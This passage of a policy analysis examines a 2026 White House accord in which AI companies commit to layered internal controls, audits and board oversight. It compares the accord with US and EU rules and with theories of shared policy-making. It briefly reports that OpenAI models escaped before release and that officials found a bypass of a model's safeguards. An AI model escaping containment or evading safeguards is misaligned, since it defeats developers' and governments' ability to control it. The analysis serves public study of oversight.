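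The document's formal title is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* reproduces most of it. Each company agrees to four "layers of controls and audits":

1. **Internal controls.** The company monitors what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. The controls cover cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and should keep models from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways.
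2. **An internal team.** It checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. **An outside auditor or evaluator.** It independently assesses whether the controls are "operating as intended".
4. **An independent committee of the board of directors.** It receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards and best practices. They added that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations", and that they would carry out the steps whether or not a law required them.

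The meetings carry an antitrust risk, which Trump's signature does not remove. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Crowell & Moring, reports that plaintiffs had already sued AI companies for allegedly coordinating to "pace" development.

### What the accord leaves out

The four layers resemble the way a listed company checks its accounts, with internal controls, an internal audit team, an outside auditor and an audit committee. But the accord has no equivalent of the common accounting standards that financial auditors follow, the company's duty to publish its audited accounts, or the regulator that can punish it for false ones.

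The accord sets no penalties, names no government agency to supervise the companies, and gives nobody outside a company the power to stop a release. The companies do not have to publish their audits. Business Standard's *US AI accord* adds that the agreement neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies a testing method. Each company can therefore choose its own auditor, the arrangement that produced false pollution readings in Gujarat.

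The auditor's task is also narrow. If a company decided to test its models for dangerous biological knowledge once a year and did so, the auditor would report that the control was operating as intended, even if once a year was far too seldom. The companies promise to fix problems promptly but not to hold a model back in the meantime, whereas the earlier Seoul commitments included a promise to stop.

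The accord also requires less than either the June order or Warner's bill in some respects:

| | June order | Warner's bill | September accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Government access before release** | Up to 30 days, if the developer agrees | At least 45 days, compulsory | None |
| **Who sets the standard** | The NSA's director decides which models qualify | A new board in the Commerce Department | The companies |
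| **Reports of incidents** | None | Within 30 days, or 72 hours if there is an imminent threat to national security | None |

But the accord also applies during training, whereas the June order concerns models with advanced hacking skills that are about to reach outside users. OpenAI's models had escaped before release, and a company that carried out the first layer properly would be watching for that kind of failure.

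### Self-policing and its critics

Trump called the accord "morally binding", compared it to a constitution and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". When reporters asked why the public should trust the industry's leaders to regulate themselves, he replied, "Because they're outstanding people."

The companies mostly explained their decision in terms of trust. In a post reproduced in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), Zuckerberg said the controls and audits should give people more confidence in the technology. Huang said safety was how companies earned trust. The companies had commercial reasons to want that trust, because local opposition to data centres was growing and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports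 that Anthropic warned investors in its draft prospectus of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

The signatories disagreed about how much they had achieved. Amodei called the accord only "a start" and said the way to deal with the risks was "still under discussion". Sacks, who had opposed regulation, announced that the companies were now accepting responsibility for safety.

Outside experts were divided too. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought the accord balanced regulation with the freedom companies need to innovate, including in safety research. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that it was wise to trust companies so much to police themselves after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, wanted legal liability and regulation. He also wanted a change in the race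 between developers, which he blamed for unsafe decisions.

AP also noted that the companies were already taking some of the steps in some form or had promised to. OpenAI and Anthropic, for example, had used outside testers for years. The most visible change may therefore be at companies that had done less, if they carry out all four layers.

### The task force and the first deadlines

At the signing, Trump spoke of a committee of about ten people to "watch over the whole enterprise". On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under four officials: Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence; Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Crowell & Moring, the force is to coordinate federal AI policy and report on the technology's risks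 and opportunities within 120 days, or by the start of February 2027. The Federal Trade Commission might treat a broken promise as deceptive, but the same was true of the 2023 commitments.

The accord contained no dates. Members of the task force met the six companies on 3 December and agreed on the first dates, according to a White House statement reported by CNA (2026).

| Layer | What the companies agreed to do |
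|---|---|
| Internal controls | Announce a process for introducing them by 31 December 2026, and have minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
| Internal team | Form it by 31 December |
| Outside auditor | Hire one by 31 December |
| Board committee | "Aim" to have it meet by 31 January to review compliance with the accord |

These dates make the accord easier to check. In January a journalist or a senator can ask each company who its auditor is, although the company does not have to answer. The deadlines are in an awkward order, because the auditors may start work a month before the minimum standards are due. The standards are also internal, so one company's minimum may be lower than another's. As of 5 December none of the deadlines had arrived.

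### Pressure on individual companies

The administration's strongest known action against an AI company was unrelated to the accord. On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of its more powerful Mythos 5, with safeguards against hacking. Three days later Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, and threatened it with criminal and civil penalties. The order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company said it could not block only foreigners at short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone, according to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026).

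The government's reasons were not entirely clear. Lutnick's letter mentioned a risk that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia would use the models, according to The Straits Times' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). But Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* reported that the letter did not explain why the restrictions were necessary. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, but it considered the weakness minor. An official told Fox Business that the company's "recklessness" in dealing with the weakness had damaged the government's trust (Lawrence, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, 2026).

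A person close to Anthropic told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 and approved it before its release. If so, cooperating with voluntary tests did not protect the company from a compulsory order days later. Anthropic said officials should be able to block unsafe releases under a law with a transparent and fair process, but that this order did not meet that standard (AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026)).

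On 26 June Lutnick exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the controls on Mythos 5, but not from those on Fable 5. Ruwitch and Simon (2026) reported in *Trump administration partially lifts export ban on Anthropic's most advanced AI model* that, at about the same time, OpenAI agreed to let the administration screen the first users of its new model. OpenAI called this a short-term step towards a wider release. Jessica Ji, an analyst at Georgetown University, called the administration's approach a system of "soft compliance". In her view, a company cannot really refuse to cooperate once the White House decides that its model threatens national security.

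The legal basis for this pressure is uncertain. The Commerce Department had never before used this power over emerging technologies. Export control experts told Reuters that companies usually provide AI models by remote access, which the export rules do not cover. Anthropic might have won in court, but it negotiated instead, probably because a long lawsuit would have kept its best products off the market.

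The government can also use its position as a customer. In March the Defense Department labelled Anthropic a "supply-chain risk", according to Reuters' *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most advanced AI models, Axios reports*. The label followed Anthropic's refusal to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The government was pressing the company to remove limits on the use of its models, so this kind of leverage can be used against safeguards as well as for them.

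## How well the explanations fit AI safety commitments

The explanations for shared policy-making come from research on pensions, wages and pollution, but each implies a prediction about the agreements AI companies have signed with governments. Those governments differed in whether they had or wanted an AI law. Joe Biden wanted one in 2023 but had little chance of getting it. The European Union already had one when it published its code of practice in 2025. Donald Trump did not want one when he signed the White House accord in 2026.

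| Explanation | Prediction | White House, 2023 | EU code, 2025 | Accord, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak government | A government that can't legislate alone seeks partners | Fits | Does not fit | Mostly does not fit |
| Weakened partner | Governments deal with partners that have lost ground | Does not fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |
| Threat of a law | A likelier law brings stricter terms | Fits | Fits | Fits |
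| Expertise | Governments share decisions they can't judge themselves | Partly fits | Partly fits | Fits poorly |
| Inability to commit | Companies promise little to a government that can't bind itself | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Rivalry | Companies make costly promises only if their rivals do | Fits | Hardly tested | Fits |
| Competition with China | Governments go easy on national companies | Unclear | Partly fits | Fits |
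| Dependence on investment | Governments avoid rules that might drive investors away | Unclear | Partly fits | Fits |
| Belief that regulation is harmful | A government refuses to legislate even when it could | Does not fit | Does not fit | Mostly fits |

These ratings are judgements, and several explanations predict the same outcome, so a good fit is only modest evidence for any one of them.

### Government weakness

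When the White House brokered the 2023 commitments, Republicans controlled the House of Representatives by 222 seats to 213. Baccaro and Simoni expect a government in this position to look for partners. But unlike unions, AI companies could not head off a protest by signing, and Biden needed them because they controlled the models.

Trump's position in September 2026 was stronger. His party held both houses of Congress. It lacked the 60 votes that most bills need in the Senate, but many Democrats wanted an AI safety law too, so Congress would probably have passed one if he had asked. Instead he said that existing powers were enough.

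Hamann and Kelly's electoral theory fits the accord better. Trump signed it five weeks before the midterm elections. Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails, says there is a ‘SICK conspiracy’* (2026) describes AI as a political liability because many voters opposed new data centres and worried about their jobs. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of voters in one exit poll called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress.

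The accord let Trump show voters that he had acted. It probably didn't reassure many of them, because a company's promise to police itself means little to people who distrust the company. His party lost both houses, but Associated Press' *Democrats win the US House and Senate* attributes the defeat mainly to high prices, the Iran war and worries about corruption.

### Partners that were gaining power

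The unions that signed pacts in Ireland and Italy had been losing members, while AI companies were becoming richer and more important. According to Basu, Anthropic's draft prospectus described how it could reach a valuation of more than $2 trillion, and OpenAI was looking for investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. According to Baccaro and Simoni's curve, partners this strong should demand so much that a government prefers to act alone. Yet neither White House agreement gave the companies any definite concession.

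AI developers probably signed the safety commitments mainly because they were promising so little. Wage restraint costs union members money every month, so their leaders have to get something in return. Hiring an auditor of its own choosing costs an AI developer very little by comparison. Meta's choices support this explanation. It signed both White House agreements but refused the European code, which would have tied it to particular methods.

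AI companies are also less able than unions to block a policy. A union confederation can stop the trains until a government withdraws its pension bill, but an AI company that withheld its models in protest would lose customers to its rivals. Governments can manage without any one company's signature, as the European Commission did without Meta's.

Finally, the Trump administration had shown that it could hurt an individual company when it ordered Anthropic to restrict its best models in June 2026. In a post reproduced in *President Trump Isn't Buying the AI Doomsday Talk* (2026), an opinion piece on the conservative website Townhall, Trump claimed "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies". A company preparing to sell shares has good reason to avoid another such order. This may help explain why Anthropic signed, but the evidence is circumstantial.

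### A law in Europe and bills in Washington

The best available test of the legislative threat theory compares commitments that some of the same companies made in Europe and in Washington, and it supports the theory. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed a European code that commits them to report serious incidents, under a regulator that can demand documents and impose fines. In Washington they signed an accord that accepts audits but sets no penalty for a bad result. xAI signed the whole accord but only one chapter of the European code. The companies' character or technology can't explain these differences. The drafting process could, since independent experts wrote the European text, but the experts could write a demanding code only because companies that refused it would still face the law.

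A federal law was unlikely when the companies signed the accord. Two weeks earlier, Everett and Gold (2026), in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*, had judged that Congress's chance to act before the elections was essentially gone. On the day of the signing, they reported that the two senators leading the talks, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, expected no committee action before the elections. WLRN lists other members of Congress who had introduced or announced plans for a compulsory kill switch, standards for AI agents and a permanent ban on superintelligence, but having many competing bills did not make any one of them likely to pass. In Segerson and Miceli's model, an unlikely law still produces an agreement, but the firm does very little under it.

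The model also assumes that companies want to avoid the law, but in September 2026 the heads of several AI companies were asking for more oversight and the president was refusing. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, explains the companies' requests with Bruce Yandle's theory of "bootleggers and Baptists", in which an industry that profits from a rule joins campaigners who sincerely believe in it. On this view, large AI developers support safety rules because smaller rivals would find them harder to afford.

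That is a real danger, but it fits the main House bill poorly. The FRONTIER Act would apply only to developers that train models with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, which would exclude most small companies. The developers may also have wanted a rule that would bind their closest rivals, or their models' behavior may have frightened them.

The elections made a federal law more likely, but not by much while Trump is president. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame et al., 2026) reports that the Democrats have at least 259 seats in the new House and 56 in the Senate. Trump has vowed to veto their bills. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house, so if every member voted, the Democrats would need up to 31 Republicans in the House and 11 in the Senate.

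The companies agreed to the accord's first deadlines on 3 December, a month after the vote. A stronger threat would lead companies to agree to deadlines, but the accord would have needed them eventually anyway.

### Pressure from the states

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws, but Congress has not. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents within 15 days. New York will require similar frameworks from 1 January 2027, and incident reports within 72 hours, according to "New York RAISE Act" (The Paypers, November 2026). Illinois will also be the first state to require annual independent audits, starting in 2028, according to "Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI" by the law firm Morrison Foerster (July 2026).

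These laws probably reduced what companies gave up by signing the accord. A developer that will need an outside auditor in Illinois in 2028 gives up little by hiring one in 2026. But no state offered to hold off if the companies signed, so the laws were not the usual kind of legislative threat. Their main effect may have been to make companies want a federal law to replace the state ones.

The industry complains about having to follow many different rules. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group, counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, of which 131 became law, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Its president, Matt Schruers, told a panel in December 2026 that inconsistent rules are especially expensive for small businesses (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*,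 2026).

Republicans in Washington have tried several times to override state AI laws. (Lawyers call this federal pre-emption, which is different from pre-emption by firms.)

| Date | Attempt | Result |
|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | A ten-year ban on state AI laws in a budget bill | The Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1 |
| December 2025 | An executive order to challenge state laws and deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" ones | No court ruling by late November 2026 |
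| March 2026 | A White House request for a "minimally burdensome national standard" | No law |
| June 2026 | A House draft to override state rules on how companies build models, for three years | No law |
| July 2026 | The FRONTIER Act, which would bar new state duties on risk transparency, audits and incident reports | A sponsor is rewriting it |
| July 2026 | A proposed Federal Trade Commission statement that some state laws must give way | The commission asked for comments |

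The executive order followed another failed attempt in Congress to override state AI laws. Republican lawmakers were again circulating language to do so in November 2025, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). Trump's weakness in Congress therefore explains his orders against the states better than it explains his accord with the companies.

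The clearest retreat came in Colorado, which replaced its 2024 AI law in May 2026 before any court had ruled on lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, said the new version removed "many important safety and testing requirements". The lawsuits may not have been decisive, because Colorado's governor already had doubts about the old law and, as Kraus notes, had supported a federal moratorium in 2025.

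Frontier AI companies remained under pressure despite the attempts to override state laws. Illinois enacted its law seven months after the executive order. In November 2026 Lori Trahan, the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, proposed changing the bill to preserve stricter state laws. The Democrats also gained six governorships, and Lau and colleagues think the states may now move faster than Congress.

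### Expertise, commitment and rivalry

Governments' need for expertise explains the 2023 commitments reasonably well. The US government had no AI safety institute in July 2023, and the companies knew most about their own models. Regulators still have far fewer resources than the companies. Britain gave its institute £100 million over two years, which Chatham House, a foreign policy institute, says is less than major AI companies spend in a week. The comparison exaggerates the problem, because testing a model costs much less than building one.

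But a lack of expertise can't explain why the 2026 accord left the standards to the companies, because by then the government had its own testers. The European Union got its expertise from independent specialists and kept the power to enforce the law. A government that lacks expertise therefore has a reason to consult companies, but it doesn't have to let them set the standards.

All three agreements fit the commitment theory. Neither American president could bind his successor, and neither got a promise that would be very expensive to keep. The European code offers a steadier reward because it rests on a law, and companies accepted more. However, the same law provides both the threat and the reward, so the comparison can't show which of them led companies to accept more. A better test would be a case where an American government asked for an expensive promise and companies refused because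 they didn't trust it to keep its side of the bargain. There is no public sign that this happened in 2023 or 2026.

Rivalry explains why the accord contains no common limit on the pace of development. Less than three weeks before they signed it, the heads of four leading developers had called for a slowdown or supported one. Sam Altman said that AI companies would need the government's help "for international coordination", which no single company can arrange. OpenAI and Anthropic had also loosened their own safety policies and pointed to less careful rivals.

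A company that only wanted fewer restrictions could make the same argument about competition. The companies' public support for slowing down together is some evidence that they meant it, but nobody has offered them a binding limit, so that support has been easy to give.

The European code is a weak test of the rivalry theory. Meta's refusal to sign did not cause the other companies to leave, but they had little reason to follow Meta, since the law applies to every company whether or not it signs the code.

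### Motives the older theories leave out

Theories of pacts and pollution agreements mostly assume that a government would want stricter rules if it could get them easily, but some governments have reasons not to want them at all.

One is international competition. Trump told reporters in September 2026 that "whoever wins AI, wins," and argued that limits on AI would please only China. Kraus describes a similar change of mind in France, which had proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models. About 18 months later, in late 2023, France joined Germany and Italy in opposing binding rules for these models and recommended voluntary self-regulation instead. In between, the French company Mistral had raised €105 million. One of its co-founders, a former French minister, warned that high compliance costs could "kill" it.

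A government that wants a national company to win will prefer promises that the company can easily keep. But competition with China does not rule out a law. John Thune, the Republican leader in the Senate, said Congress could guard against the worst threats without harming America's position in that competition. Governments can also coordinate across borders when they want to. Townhall reports that in August 2026 all the G20 countries, including China and Russia, agreed to non-binding principles that discourage new AI regulators. Trump used this kind of diplomacy to keep regulation light, rather than to slow development as Altman wanted.

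Another motive is governments' dependence on private investment. Charles Lindblom argued in *Politics and Markets* (1977) that companies can influence a government without threatening it. If they invest less, people lose their jobs and blame the politicians, so governments try to keep investors confident. "Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree..." (Fortune, October 2026) lists 2026 spending plans for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta that add up to as much as $740 billion. AI-related shares fell worldwide on 14 September, after the calls for a slowdown, and Trump rejected new guardrails the same day. But he had resisted regulation for much longer, so the fall in share prices does not explain his position.

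Britain is a better example of Lindblom's argument. Its government has had a large majority since 2024, so a weak position in parliament can't explain why it put off the AI rules it had promised and, as Chatham House reports, concentrated on attracting American investment instead.

Pepper Culpepper refined this argument in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011). He found that business usually gets its way on technical questions that voters ignore, but loses that advantage when voters pay attention. The results in 2026 partly fit his finding. Voters passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, which people can see from their homes. They had no comparable say over who audits an AI model or what the auditor checks, and the accord left those questions to the companies.

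The last motive is a belief that regulation does more harm than good. The Trump administration said in its AI Action Plan that AI is "far too important to smother in bureaucracy at this early stage". This belief explains better than the other theories why the president refused new rules even when leading companies were asking for them. People who favour AI safety rules sometimes share part of this worry. Wildeford, in *The promises and perils of voluntary commitments for AI safety*, points out that American environmental reviews have delayed clean energy projects for years.

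Yet the same administration forced Anthropic to restrict two models within days of their release. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He seems to object less to government power over AI companies than to general rules, which would limit his discretion as well as theirs.

### Whether the governments shared anything

The accord is mostly self-regulation signed by a president. It hardly counts as a negotiated agreement, because the government gave up nothing definite. Trump did not propose a law, but that was not a concession, because he did not want a law.

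A government shares power only in a loose sense when it leaves a public problem to private companies and endorses their solution. Counting that as sharing would make almost any unregulated industry a partner in policy-making. The 2023 commitments come closer to shared policy-making because the White House brokered the text, but it offered no concession either. The European code is a public voluntary programme attached to a statute, and the EU kept its authority.

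Baccaro and Simoni's theory is meant to explain why governments give unions a real say over reforms. The American agreements gave AI companies discretion without much bargaining, so the companies' growing strength is weak evidence against the theory.

### Preparing the way for a law or delaying it

Wildeford argues that voluntary commitments are often an early stage of regulation. Airlines adopted safety practices through their associations before the US government turned many of them into rules. A common practice can also affect lawsuits, because courts often judge whether a company was careless by comparing it with others in its industry.

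The state laws are good evidence for this view. In Seoul in 2024, companies promised to publish safety policies, and twelve had done so by March 2025. California then required the largest developers to publish them, and New York and Illinois followed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator, plans to reintroduce a similar bill in Utah. The voluntary agreements also influenced other governments. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, said the G7's code of conduct for AI developers was "built heavily upon" the 2023 commitments.

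Turning a promise into law lets a government penalize a company that breaks it. California, for example, can fine a large developer that fails to follow its own framework. But the developer can still rewrite the framework if it publishes its reasons within 30 days, so the law kept the main weakness of the Seoul commitments.

Critics reply that voluntary promises give politicians an excuse to delay legislation. France, Germany and Italy offered self-regulation as an alternative to binding European rules in 2023, and Chatham House says that French and German lobbying weakened the final requirements. The accord mentions a law only as a later possibility. The danger is greatest when voluntary promises accompany an attempt to override state laws. The 2025 moratorium would have blocked those laws for ten years without replacing them with federal safety rules, leaving the companies' promises to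 fill much of the gap.

The R Street Institute would welcome some delay in public regulation. It argues that regulation crowds out private alternatives, such as insurers and competing standards bodies, before they have time to develop. That argument is weakest for catastrophic risks, because customers' choices give little protection against them.

There is little evidence so far that the accord delayed a federal law. The Senate talks had stalled before the signing, and Mark Warner said two days afterwards that he would keep pushing his bill, as Belmore reports. The same companies' promises came before both a law in California and inaction in Congress, so the promises can't have decided the outcome. They seem to have influenced what the laws required more than whether legislators passed them.

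Even a short delay could matter, because AI is developing much faster than aviation did. Fiefia objected to a three-year federal override on these grounds, saying, "Three years is a lifetime in AI."
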